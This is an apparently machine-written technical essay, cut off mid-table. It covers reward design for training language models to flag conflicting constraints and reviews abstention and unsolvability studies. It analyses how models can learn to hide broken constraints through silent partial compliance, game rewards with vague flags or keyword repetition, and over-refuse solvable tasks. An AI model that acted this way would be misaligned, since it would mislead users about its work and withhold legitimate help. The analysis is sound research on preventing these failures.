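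The user's purpose is the best guide when the prompt reveals it, although the model can misread it and a verifier can't easily check it. It is therefore reasonable for the model to follow any stated priority first, then the evident purpose, and otherwise to choose the response that breaks only one constraint and misses it by the least. The later instruction should decide only when the user appears to be making a correction. He and colleagues observed that models tend to obey whichever constraint comes last, but this doesn't justify training them to do so.

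### Notes that break the constraints

Telling the user about a broken constraint can break others. The partial version above includes a two-sentence note of 33 words. If the constraints applied to the whole response, the note would bring it to seven sentences and 83 words, and the response would break three constraints instead of one.

Letter bans cause the same problem, because a note saying that the response avoids the letter "j" contains a "j". Training with verifiers that count such notes as part of the answer would teach models to leave them out.

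The usual solution is to separate the answer from the commentary, as Vasileva did with answer tags. The details of the extraction matter:

- If a response contains several tagged answers, the program scores the last, which allows for a model that revises its work.
- If the closing tag is missing, the program still scores the text after the opening tag, so that a response cut short gets credit for what it completed.
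- If there are no tags at all, the program scores the whole response.

These rules suit a test of ordinary compliance, but two of them would cause problems in training on conflicts. A model that offered two tagged versions would get a score only for the second, so each version needs its own label. And when the tags are missing, any comments are scored as part of the answer. Twelve of Vasileva's 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro used them only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. For training, it would be better to record missing tags as a separate formatting error than to let them change the scores for length and letters.

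Separation also creates a loophole. If nothing outside the tags counts, a model could write a 50-word notice inside them and put the rest of the product information in the "comment". The developer can prevent this by limiting the length of comments and having a judging model check that they contain only an explanation.

Chatbot users rarely want to see tags, so a line, a quotation block or a separate text box can mark where the notice ends. If the user says the constraints cover the entire response, the model can sometimes write a notice that obeys them. For example, "I avoided the tenth letter of the alphabet" contains no "j". If a prompt bans "e" and requires "telephone", a model that leaves the word out could write "That word contains a symbol you ban, so I can't do both", which contains no "e". Such notices are a little awkward but clear enough.

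It is harder when a program will read the output. OpenAI notes that applications often need a precise format, and a friendly sentence before the data can make the whole response unreadable to them. JSON, for example, has no standard way to include comments. The best solution is for the application's developer to provide a field for problems in advance:

```json
{
  "notice": "Your new kettle comes with a warranty ...",
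  "unmet_constraint": "at least 12 words in each sentence",
  "reason": "5 x 12 = 60 words, but the limit is 50"
}
```

The application can then show the reason to a person or reject the notice automatically. If the format has no field for the reason, the model shouldn't invent one, because an unexpected field may also cause an error. It may be able to use an existing status field, return an empty value that the format allows, or report the problem in a separate log.

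When none of these is available, the model has to choose between valid output with no mention of the conflict and an explanation that the program can't parse. Valid output is probably better for a low-stakes notice, but for anything important, a visible failure is safer than a notice that only appears to meet the specification. Training can't fix this because the problem is in the format.

### When to ask and when to write

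The choice between asking and drafting depends partly on how likely the model is to guess wrong. Let p be the chance that the user wants a different repair, a the time it takes the user to answer a question or send a correction, and d the time spent reading a draft that turns out to be wrong. A question always costs a. A draft with a note costs nothing extra if the guess is right, and a + d if it is wrong. Drafting is therefore cheaper on average when:

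p × (a + d) < a

Suppose the three repairs to the product notice are equally likely, so p is 2/3. If a reply takes the user 30 seconds and they read four words a second, a wrong 50-word draft wastes 12.5 seconds of reading. The draft takes up about 28 seconds of the user's time on average and the question takes up 30, so the difference is small. For a 2,000-word report with the same odds, a draft would take up nearly six minutes on average, so the model should ask.

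The break-even length in this example is 60 words. If the prompt makes the user's purpose clear enough to reduce p to 1/5, the break-even length rises to 480 words. Several independent conflicts lower it. If each of two conflicts has two equally likely repairs, as in the email to the software developer, a guess is right only a quarter of the time.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that the user reads the note and can undo a wrong choice. When a mistake would be expensive or permanent, that cost belongs in the calculation too and will usually outweigh the few seconds saved by not asking. If no one can reply, a question produces no notice at all, so the comparison is between an imperfect notice and none. This gives a simple rule:

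| | A wrong choice is cheap to undo | A wrong choice is costly |
|---|---|---|
| The user can reply | Write the best version and name the broken constraint, or offer two versions if the text is short and two repairs are equally likely | Ask before writing or acting |
| No one can reply | Write the best version and record the broken constraint where the application will find it | Stop and return an error that names the conflict |

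To teach this rule, a developer would need training examples that put the same conflict in different settings. The product notice could appear once in an ordinary chat, once where the model has permission to order the labels, and once in an automated system with a field for reporting problems. Each training record would need to include how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone can answer the model's questions, since the constraints alone don't determine the right response.

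When the model can't tell whether anyone will reply, and a mistake would do little harm, a draft with a separate note is the safer default. A person can then correct the model's choice, and an automated system still gets a notice it can use.

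## How can the wanted behaviour be rewarded?

Once a developer decides how the model should respond to a conflict between constraints, training needs a reward that ranks those responses above silent partial compliance. The rewards developers now use for constraints either do the opposite or have no effect.

### What ordinary rewards teach on a conflict

A common reward is the share of constraints that a response meets. Ren and colleagues use it, and so does *RECAST* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which trains models on prompts with many constraints. For the product notice, the highest possible score is 3 out of 4. A response of five 10-word sentences that mentions the warranty scores this maximum of 0.75, even if it doesn't explain why the sentences are short.

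A clarifying question scores lower. If the verifiers check only the text of a notice, the question gets 0 because it has no notice. If they check the whole response, the question in the previous section gets 0.5 by accident, because it is two long sentences totalling 37 words. Adding an honest note below the 50-word notice lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.25 if the verifiers count the note as part of the notice.

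The result of GRPO's comparison within a group is called the response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

rᵢ is the reward for response i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes three silent notices, which each get a reward of 0.75, and one question, which gets 0. The mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.325. Each silent notice then has an advantage of 0.58 and the question has an advantage of −1.73, so training makes the model less likely to ask.

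An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if a response meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. On the product notice, every response gets 0, which is also the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt under GRPO. DAPO, a variant of GRPO used in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), drops prompts whose responses all get the same reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, it would discard every conflicting prompt that the developer's filters had missed.

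Some rewards combine the two approaches. In *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a program gives 1 point if the response meets all the constraints on length, format and keywords, and a judging model gives 1 point if it meets all the others, such as tone. The reward is the average of the two scores. If the product notice also had to sound friendly, the program would still give every notice 0, because no notice can meet all the constraints it checks. A friendly notice would earn 0.5 and an unfriendly one 0, so the model would learn about tone but not about the conflict.

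A general quality score doesn't solve the problem either. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added up the rewards for individual constraints and found this could make a model neglect the task. Given a prompt about how a flower shop could maximise its profit, with certain keywords required, the model printed the keywords over and over. To prevent this, they had a reward model rate how well each response answered the prompt, then added 1 for a good rating or subtracted 0.5 for a poor one. They applied this only to responses that had already earned some reward from the verifiers, so a well-written notice that didn't mention the conflict between constraints would get the bonus, but a question that scored 0 could not.

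### A reward that uses the label

A developer who built the prompt knows whether its constraints conflict, and the reward can use that label:

| | The model answers without a flag | The model flags a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable prompt | 1 if it meets every constraint | a |
| Conflicting prompt | b | 1 |

To apply the table, a judging model has to decide whether each response flags a conflict. The categories in ConInstruct would be a good start. For sound prompts, He and colleagues separate responses that carry out the request from those that ask about a conflict that isn't there.

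The values of a and b determine how sure a model should be before it flags. Let q be the probability, given what the model can tell from the prompt, that the constraints conflict. If the model can always comply with a satisfiable prompt, the expected rewards are:

- flagging: q + (1 − q) × a
- answering without a flag: q × b + (1 − q)

Flagging pays more when q × (1 − b) is greater than (1 − q) × (1 − a), which gives the threshold:

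q > (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b))

With a = 0 and b = 0, the threshold is 0.5. If the developer keeps the ordinary reward of 0.75 for silent partial compliance, the threshold rises to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. A model that was 75% sure of a conflict would then earn more reward on average by not mentioning it.

Real models don't always comply with satisfiable prompts, and some of their flags are wrong about the cause. Let s be the chance that the model meets every constraint of a satisfiable prompt, and p the chance that its flag on a conflicting prompt passes whatever check the developer applies. The threshold becomes:

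q > (s − a) / ((s − a) + (p − b))

This holds when s is greater than a and p is greater than b.

| Case | a | b | s | p | Flagging pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for silence or false flags | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Partial credit for silence | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Penalty for false flags | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Constraints the model rarely meets | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
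| Flags often wrong about the cause | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Flags often wrong, with credit for silence | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.4 | Never |

The fourth case is a soft conflict, with roughly the success rate that Vasileva measured for eight constraints. Here, flagging a conflict has a higher expected reward than attempting the prompt once the probability of a true conflict exceeds 0.06, so training on this reward would lead the model to call hard prompts impossible. A penalty of −0.5 for false flags raises that threshold to 0.36.

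These thresholds are calculations, and no one seems to have tested this reward on conflicting text constraints. In the closest test, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and logic puzzles with a method called UnsolvableRL. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or for correctly marking a problem as unsolvable, 0 for a wrong answer, and −0.5 for marking a solvable problem as unsolvable. They derive a threshold that matches the one above with b = 0 and p = 1. If the model solves 10% of solvable problems, the threshold is 0.375 with the penalty and 0.09 without it. They conclude that without the penalty, the model would eventually reject everything.

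Their experiment doesn't support this. After 120 training steps without the penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 61% of the solvable problems and identified 85% of the unsolvable ones. With the penalty, it solved 63% and identified 82%. The assumed 10% was probably too low, since this model solved 43% of the solvable problems before training. Harsher penalties did make the model flag fewer problems as unsolvable, as the formula predicts. After 40 steps, it identified 76% of the unsolvable problems with a penalty of −0.5 and 69% with −2, while the share of solvable problems it solved rose by only one percentage point.

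UnsolvableRL also allows the response that a problem is beyond the model's abilities. The reward for this response is λ × (τ − β), where β is the share of correct answers in the group, τ is a target that rises during training, and λ scales the reward. The reward is positive only when β is below τ. With a similar option for text, a model could report that it had failed to satisfy constraints in a soft conflict without calling them impossible.

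Rewards for factual questions have a similar structure. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In its experiments, a reward that treated abstaining the same as a wrong answer soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same values for correct and wrong answers but lets the developer adjust the value for abstaining.

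### Why the model may learn a different threshold

With standard GRPO, the values of a and b can have no effect. Suppose a group of four responses to the product notice contains one correct flag and three silent notices. The flag's advantage is 1.73 and each silent notice's is −0.58, whether b is 0 or 0.75, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any gap between two rewards to the same size. The value of a cancels in the same way on satisfiable prompts. If the model flags both kinds of prompt equally often, the push towards flagging on a conflicting prompt is as large as the push against it on a satisfiable one. The threshold is then 0.5 again, so flagging increases only if more than half of the prompts conflict, whatever the values of a and b.

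*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect for factual questions. The rewards were 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. With λ = 4.5, a model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. The paper proved that once a model abstains nearly all the time, every penalty has the same effect under GRPO as a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%. In tests that trained a small decision layer on top of a fixed model, changing λ had no effect at such high abstention rates, as predicted.

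A developer can preserve the intended threshold by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A correct flag in the group of four then gets an advantage of 0.75 when b is 0 and 0.19 when b is 0.75.

This doesn't prevent every failure. Che and colleagues also trained a full model without the division, on a mix of questions where answering everything lost points on average. Within ten steps, the model had almost stopped answering questions that it still got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. A model trained on conflicting prompts could similarly learn to flag everything. If half the prompts conflict, the model meets every constraint on half of the others, and a and b are both 0, then flagging everything earns 0.5 on average and flagging nothing earns 0.25. The developer should therefore start with satisfiable prompts that the model can usually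 complete.

The sampled responses may also contain no flags to reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) notes that its reward for clarifying questions has no effect when none of the sampled responses asks one. GPT-4o flagged the conflict in at most 2.5% of its responses to ConInstruct prompts with one or two conflicts. At a rate of 2.5%, about two-thirds of groups of 16 responses would contain no flag. A short round of supervised training on good flags would give reinforcement learning some flags to reward.

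### Scoring the content of a flag

If any flag on a conflicting prompt earns the full reward of 1, the model can get that reward on every such prompt by adding "Some of your requirements may conflict" to every response, without ever doing the arithmetic. If the judge also overlooks this hedged sentence on satisfiable prompts, the model would lose no reward there either.

A better reward checks whether the flag names the minimal conflicting set. Let N be the constraints that the flag names and M the minimal conflicting set. A simple score is the number of constraints in both, divided by the number in either:

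set score = |N ∩ M| / |N ∪ M|

The set score penalises leaving out part of the conflict and naming constraints that aren't part of it. If the response includes a draft, the draft score is the number of constraints the draft meets divided by the largest number that can be met together, which is three for the product notice. The reward for a flag is the set score times the draft score, or the set score alone when the model asks the user instead of drafting.

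| Response to the product notice | Set score | Draft score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the three length constraints and asks which to change | 1 | No draft | 1 |
| Names all three and drafts 5 sentences of 10 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names all three and drafts 5 sentences of 11 words | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Names all four constraints, with the 10-word draft | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Names only the word limit, with the 10-word draft | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
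| "Some of your requirements may conflict", with the 10-word draft | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reward for flagging alone would give all six responses 1.

Listing every constraint still scores 0.75 in this example. With five more compatible constraints in the prompt, it would score only about 0.33, which is another reason to include compatible constraints in the training prompts. If b is 0, a vague flag scores the same as silence. It is a little more useful to the reader, so a developer could give it a small reward, such as 0.1.

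Some prompts need adjustments to this formula. If there are several minimal conflicting sets, the flag should identify all of them. Each set it names could be matched to a different reference set, just as Saparina and Lapata match each interpretation's answer to a different reference answer. If the user has said which constraint matters most, a draft that keeps it should get full credit even if another draft would meet more constraints. A judging model should also check that the draft makes sense, as Pyatkin and colleagues' experience with the flower shop suggests, because five sentences of ten random words, one of them "warranty", would otherwise get a perfect draft score.

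A program can calculate the set score if the model lists the constraints in a separate field. Otherwise a judging model must read the explanation, which introduces errors like those of the SEIF Judger. A developer can also check whether a flag is true of the feasible twin. A vague flag such as "Your length requirements are hard to combine" is equally true of both prompts, while "you need 60 words but allow only 50" is true only of the infeasible one.

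*Asking What Matters* (2026) uses a comparable check for questions about software tasks. Its reward filters out sets in which too many questions are already answered in the task description or could apply to almost any task. It then scores the remaining sets on whether the user could answer the questions and whether the information requested matters. *SpeakRL* (2025) likewise rewards both when the model asks and what it asks.

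The best evidence for checking the content comes from another setting. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether short programs were correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward of b, without being checked. The answer "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. A silent notice is like the unchecked "correct", and a flag that names the conflicting constraints is like "buggy" with a failing input.

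When a program is buggy, claiming a bug earns a higher average reward than giving the unchecked answer if p × r is greater than b. Here p is how often the model's examples work, r is the reward for a claim with a working example, and b is the reward for the unchecked answer. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic problems and school mathematics. In runs where p × r started above b, the model never ended up giving the unchecked answer almost every time. If the rule carries over to conflicts and a correct flag earns 1, b has to be lower than the rate at which the model names the right constraints. If a model names them correctly 40% of the time, the usual reward of 0.75 for a silent notice would be far too high.

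They also compared this reward with a lottery, which rewarded the equivalent of "buggy" at random, at the rate the model's proofs had passed before training. On logic problems where p × r was 5% below b, all four models with checked proofs recovered from an early decline, while all four trained with the lottery stopped giving the honest answer. In two other pairs of runs where p × r was above b, the share of valid proofs rose from 77% to 86% or 87% with the check and stayed at 77% with the lottery. Rewarding every flag without checking its content would probably have the same weakness, since getting better at finding the conflict would not increase the model's reward.

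### Rewarding questions and drafts differently

The reward so far treats a good question and a good draft as equal. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, tested a finer scale on reasoning problems with a missing fact:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1 |
| Gives the answer as a formula containing the unknown | 0.6 |
| Says the problem can't be solved as stated | 0.3 |
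| Assumes a value and says so | −0.3 |
| Makes up a value silently | −1 |

One experiment compared a graded reward, which ranks the possible responses to such problems, with a reward given only for "I don't know". An 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.7 with the graded reward and 48.7 with the simpler one. This is a small gain, given that the test ranks responses the same way as the graded reward. Refusals appeared early in training, while questions and formulas increased more slowly.

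Copying this scale for text constraints would be a mistake. The scale penalises a response that assumes a value and says so, and a 50-word notice with a note about its short sentences is a similar response. An invented value makes the answer to a mathematics problem useless, but a short notice based on a wrong guess may need only one more message to fix. The rewards should depend on whether anyone can answer a question and how serious a mistake would be. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) takes this approach by giving the model explicit penalties and training it to get the highest reward under them.

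Training can also reward a question for what it achieves. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trains a model with a simulated user who knows the real request, and rewards both the final answer and how much information each question obtained. For the product notice, the simulated user might reply that the limit should have been 60, and the verifiers would then check the new notice. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) rewards models for stopping when a fact is missing, but warns that the gains may not fully carry over to real users, who may be unsure or refuse to answer. A simulated user who always answers clearly could teach a model to ask too often.

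### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to introduce flags, because a generator that has recorded the conflict and its repairs can also write the explanation. One method, R-Tuning, trains a model to state whether it is sure of its answer. According to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), each training example contains the correct answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on whether the original model got the question right. A conflict label, by contrast, is the same for every model. R-Tuning's approach would better suit soft conflicts, which depend on what the model can do.

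However, supervised examples only show the model what to write. Most words in a flagged draft belong to the notice, so much of the training teaches the model to write about kettles. A preference pair can isolate the flag. For the product notice, the preferred response could be the 50-word draft from the previous section with a shorter note:

> Your new kettle comes with a warranty against electrical faults. ... Call the number on the box if anything stops working.
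>
> Note: Five sentences of 12 words need 60 words, but your limit is 50, so I used 10 words in each.

The rejected response is the same notice without the note. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training on such pairs, the loss depends on how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one. Both responses begin with the notice, so its probability is the same in each and cancels out. The only remaining difference is whether the model adds the note or stops. If the note came before the notice, the notice's probability would no longer cancel exactly.

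The feasible twin needs the opposite pair, in which the preferred response is a correct 60-word notice and the rejected one adds a false claim that the constraints conflict. Using both pairs prevents the model from learning that longer responses are always better. Another pair could have the note above as the preferred response and "I did my best to balance your requirements" as the rejected one, which would teach the model to be specific.

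The usual method of building preference pairs for constraints excludes conflicting prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one, but no response to a conflicting prompt can meet every constraint. On the same satisfiable prompts, GRPO did better than DPO, reaching 86% on IFEval against 77% when both started from a model with only supervised training. They point out that good pairs were hard to find because most models passed the same easy prompts and failed the same hard ones. That problem is smaller for conflicting prompts, since a generator can write both responses, so GRPO's advantage may not carry over to them.

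According to *KARL* (2026), research on abstention has moved from preference pairs towards automatically checked rewards, partly to avoid having people label preferences. For conflicting constraints, a reasonable order is supervised training on a small set of examples, then training on preference pairs like those above, then reinforcement learning with the set and draft scores. No one seems to have compared these stages on conflicting text constraints.

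### Why the feasible twin belongs in the same batch

GRPO compares responses to one prompt at a time, but each update changes the whole model. When a flag on the product notice earns a high reward, the model becomes more likely to flag other prompts too, including the twin with a 60-word limit. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover on logic problems. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one problem changed the model's verdict on other problems by almost the same amount whether or not those problems had the same correct verdict.

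If the twin is in the same batch, its responses push the model's update in the opposite direction. The parts of the two updates that would make the model flag everything or nothing tend to cancel out. The remaining update depends on how the prompts differ, which for the product notice is the word limit. If the model trained on many conflicts and then on many twins, it could swing between flagging too often and too rarely.

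In two experiments, models trained without one of the two kinds became worse at recognising it. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model only on buggy programs, and within 30 steps the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% before training to zero. When Peng and colleagues removed the unsolvable problems from UnsolvableRL training but kept the penalty for false flags, the share of unsolvable test problems that their smaller model identified fell from 42% before training to 4%.

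The conflicting prompt and its twin also need comparable rewards. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the reward for a valid example of a bug was about four times the reward for calling a correct program correct. After 100 steps, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs, down from 80% and 74%. Giving a reward of 1 both for correctly flagging the conflict and for fully complying with the twin avoids that imbalance.

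Studies of other tasks used different proportions. Tong and colleagues tested training sets where 10%, 30% or 50% of problems lacked a fact. The 50% mix produced the best responses to those problems but lower scores on ordinary reasoning, so they chose 30%. Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous requests for every clear one, because the ambiguous ones were harder to learn. They rewarded the model for covering every valid answer to an ambiguous request and penalised extra answers to a clear one. A natural starting point for conflicts is one twin per conflicting prompt, plus ordinary prompts to preserve the model's other skills.

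## What has training on impossible tasks achieved so far?

No published study seems to have trained a language model on contradictory lengths, formats or keywords within a single request. Studies by He and colleagues and by Gao, Gan and colleagues (*Dissecting Dissonance*, 2024) tested and prompted models on such requests but did not train any. The latter used 20,000 contradictory instructions, half of which combined text with images. The closest training experiments use mathematics problems, logic puzzles, tasks beyond a model's abilities, and pairs of conflicting messages. A small amount of this training often made models much more likely to say that a task was impossible. The gains were smaller for contradictions hidden in prose, and models usually became somewhat worse at tasks they could do.

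### Replacing answers that should have been refusals

One of the earlier experiments dealt with tasks that a text-only model cannot carry out. Zhang, Xu and Cai (2024), in *Defining Boundaries*, built the Infeasible Benchmark, which has about 1,900 such tasks and 1,850 feasible ones. The infeasible tasks require a model to:

- act in the physical world, for example by changing a car tyre
- act online, for example by booking a flight
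- take in or produce images, sound or video
- be self-aware, for example by describing a time when its actions surprised others

They also trained two small models to refuse such tasks, starting from Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with responses. In one version, they found the instructions that the model could not carry out, about 7.5% of the data, and replaced the responses with refusals. In another, they kept the existing responses and added new infeasible instructions with refusals. As a control, they replaced responses at random. The table shows the results for LLaMA2-7B. The last column shows how often a judging model preferred LLaMA2-7B's responses to those of a reference model.

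| Training data | Infeasible tasks refused | Feasible tasks refused | Responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 13% | 7% | 55% |
| Random responses replaced | 14% | 18% | 30% |
| New infeasible tasks added | 18% | 7% | 43% |
| Responses to infeasible tasks replaced | 74% | 8% | 44% |

Adding refusals did little while the data still contained responses that pretended to carry out infeasible tasks. Similarly, if a developer adds a few thousand examples whose responses clearly point out conflicting constraints, older examples whose responses meet only some of the constraints without saying so may cancel out much of the benefit. It would make sense to search the existing data for conflicts first.

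Some of the benchmark's labels are out of date because they depend on what models can do. For example, AI agents can now book flights. But the product notice will stay impossible however capable models become.

### What training on solvable problems does to refusal

Developers often improve a model's mathematics with reinforcement learning on problems that have known answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that this training makes models less likely to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Three other models refused 1% or fewer after training.

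Training on solvable problems alone may not always make models worse at detecting unsolvable ones. When Peng and colleagues trained models this way, without a penalty for false flags, a Llama model's detection rate fell from 35% to 4%, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 39% to 63%.

To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues created Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems from a collection of about 40,000, mostly from competitions, in one of five ways:

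- delete a key fact
- make a key fact ambiguous, such as by changing "the set {1, 2, 3, …, 2015}" to "the set of some positive integers"
- introduce a condition that clashes with real-world logic
- ask about something that isn't in the problem, such as "the previous angle" when there is only one
- delete the question itself

One of the original problems describes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The list must have run up to 69, and the erased number must be 7. Without that starting number, the list could also have run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased. Given this version, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model trained with SUM replied that it didn't know, because the starting number and the length of the list were both missing.

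Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that about 87% of those o3-mini rewrote were unanswerable. If SUM makes up 10% of the training data, then training rewards the model for refusing answerable problems in about 1.3% of the data.

### What the unanswerable problems restored, and what they cost

The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else. Shi and colleagues also told the model in every question to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The table compares training on solvable problems alone with training in which SUM replaced 10% of them.

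| Model | Unanswerable maths refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths correct | Competition maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

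The three larger models learned to refuse, while the smallest barely changed until SUM made up 30% of its data. Larger shares of SUM also reduced accuracy more. When SUM made up 50% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, although its refusals had already levelled off at a 30% share. The competition results are less certain than the others because that test has only 40 problems.

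Shi and colleagues interpret the factual results as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. That may be partly true, but all of their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the tests could not show whether a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions had also started to refuse ordinary ones, such as "What is the capital of France?"

Other evidence on whether this training harms other abilities is mixed. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with missing facts did not harm performance on hard mathematics, and that one model gained 4 points at two levels of difficulty. Each level had 50 problems, so a gain of 4 points is two more problems solved, which is better evidence of no harm than of a benefit.

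### Getting the model to explain what is wrong

SUM's reward gives full marks for "I don't know" without an explanation, which is a weakness for conflict training. Supervised training on "I don't know" labels could be worse. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on them would learn to give that answer every time. For a comparison model, the paper used a teacher model to write out its reasoning, kept 23,056 of SUM's 36,480 problems, and then added 56,780 answerable ones.

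Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, rewarded the explanation itself. They first gave a 3-billion-parameter model supervised training on 4,600 examples from several subjects, then used reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% unanswerable problems. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and the model earned another 0.7 if a judging model found that its explanation matched a reference. On answerable problems, "I don't know" cost a point. They also trained versions with parts of this method removed:

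| Version | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right explanation | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 49% | 19% |
| Supervised training only | 52% | 37% | 55% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65% | 9% | 53% | 13% |
| Both, without the reward for explanations | 65% | 50% | 56% | 17% |
| Both, full reward | 68% | 55% | 57% | 20% |
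| Both, without unanswerable problems | 4% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model refused often but rarely gave the right reason, even though the reward for a good explanation was more than twice the reward for refusing. The model probably produced too few good explanations for the reward to reinforce. Supervised examples fixed most of this, and the reward for explanations then added about five percentage points. This supports the earlier suggestion to begin conflict training with written examples of good flags and then use reinforcement learning.

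Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, since accuracy rose from 49% to 57%. But the same training without unanswerable problems (last row) reached 68% and almost eliminated wrong refusals, so learning to refuse lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

### How little training can be enough

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) changed a model's behaviour with a single unanswerable problem. The problem is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the price of the first 16 minutes is missing.

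The method uses two copies of the same model. The first copy receives the problem alone and writes 32 attempts. The second receives the problem with an instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and abstain if it isn't. At each step of an attempt, both copies give a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the first copy to reduce the average difference between them:

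difference = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the first and second copies give to token v. The difference is zero when the two copies agree, and close to zero on most answerable problems. It is large when the first copy starts to invent a price and the second would have stopped. The model therefore learns to behave without the instruction as it already does with it, and no one has to label the problem as unanswerable.

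After ten updates, Qwen3-4B handled 86% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%, and it wrongly abstained on 3% of them. The test included history and graduate-level science as well as mathematics. One pass through 1,120 mixed problems produced a smaller gain, to 77%, but barely reduced accuracy on answerable questions.

Li and Gu also varied the training problem. When they restored the missing price, the gain disappeared. Short, non-mathematical problems with missing information worked nearly as well as the payphone problem, raising the result to 77% on average. The two lowest-ranked problems brought almost no improvement. Li and Gu describe such problems as intricate puzzles with several constraints, on which even the instructed copy did not readily abstain.

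These results suggest that the model could already recognise many unanswerable questions. Before training, when Qwen3-4B identified a missing fact in its reasoning, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Training reduced that rate nearly tenfold. The failure is similar when a model detects a conflict between constraints but does not mention it in its answer.

### Contradictions instead of missing facts

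In four of SUM's five categories, the rewriter removes or blurs something. The product notice instead gives the model all the information it needs but sets requirements that can't all be met. UnsolvableQA, the dataset Peng and colleagues built for UnsolvableRL, is closer to the product notice than SUM is. It has 637 training problems, 289 of them unsolvable, and 899 test problems, 441 of them unsolvable.

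For its mathematics problems, Peng and colleagues started from a contest called AIME:

1. A reasoning model from DeepSeek solves the original problem and writes out each step.
2. The model plans a contradiction. It can add a condition that conflicts with the others, or change a step so that it breaks a basic mathematical rule.
3. Following the plan, a model writes a new problem in the style of the original.
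4. DeepSeek-R1 tries to find the contradiction without help.
5. If it fails, it sees the plan and judges the problem again. Peng and colleagues keep the problem only if DeepSeek-R1 finds it unsolvable at one of these two stages.

The last check is weak because the plan specifies which contradiction to look for, and the model may report it whether or not it is there. Peng and colleagues did check the test problems by hand.

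One of the test problems contains a contradiction that a model can't detect without first solving most of the problem. The task involves finding the greatest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. That number is 5694. Dividing it by 1000 gives a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 694, which add up to 699. The new condition is that 5694 and 699 must leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but the remainders are 3 and 6.

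The other problems are puzzles that programs can check. For example, a program makes a maze unsolvable by blocking a square that every route passes through. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results before and after the full training, which used the rewards from the previous section.

| Test problems | Solvable: correct | Unsolvable: detected |
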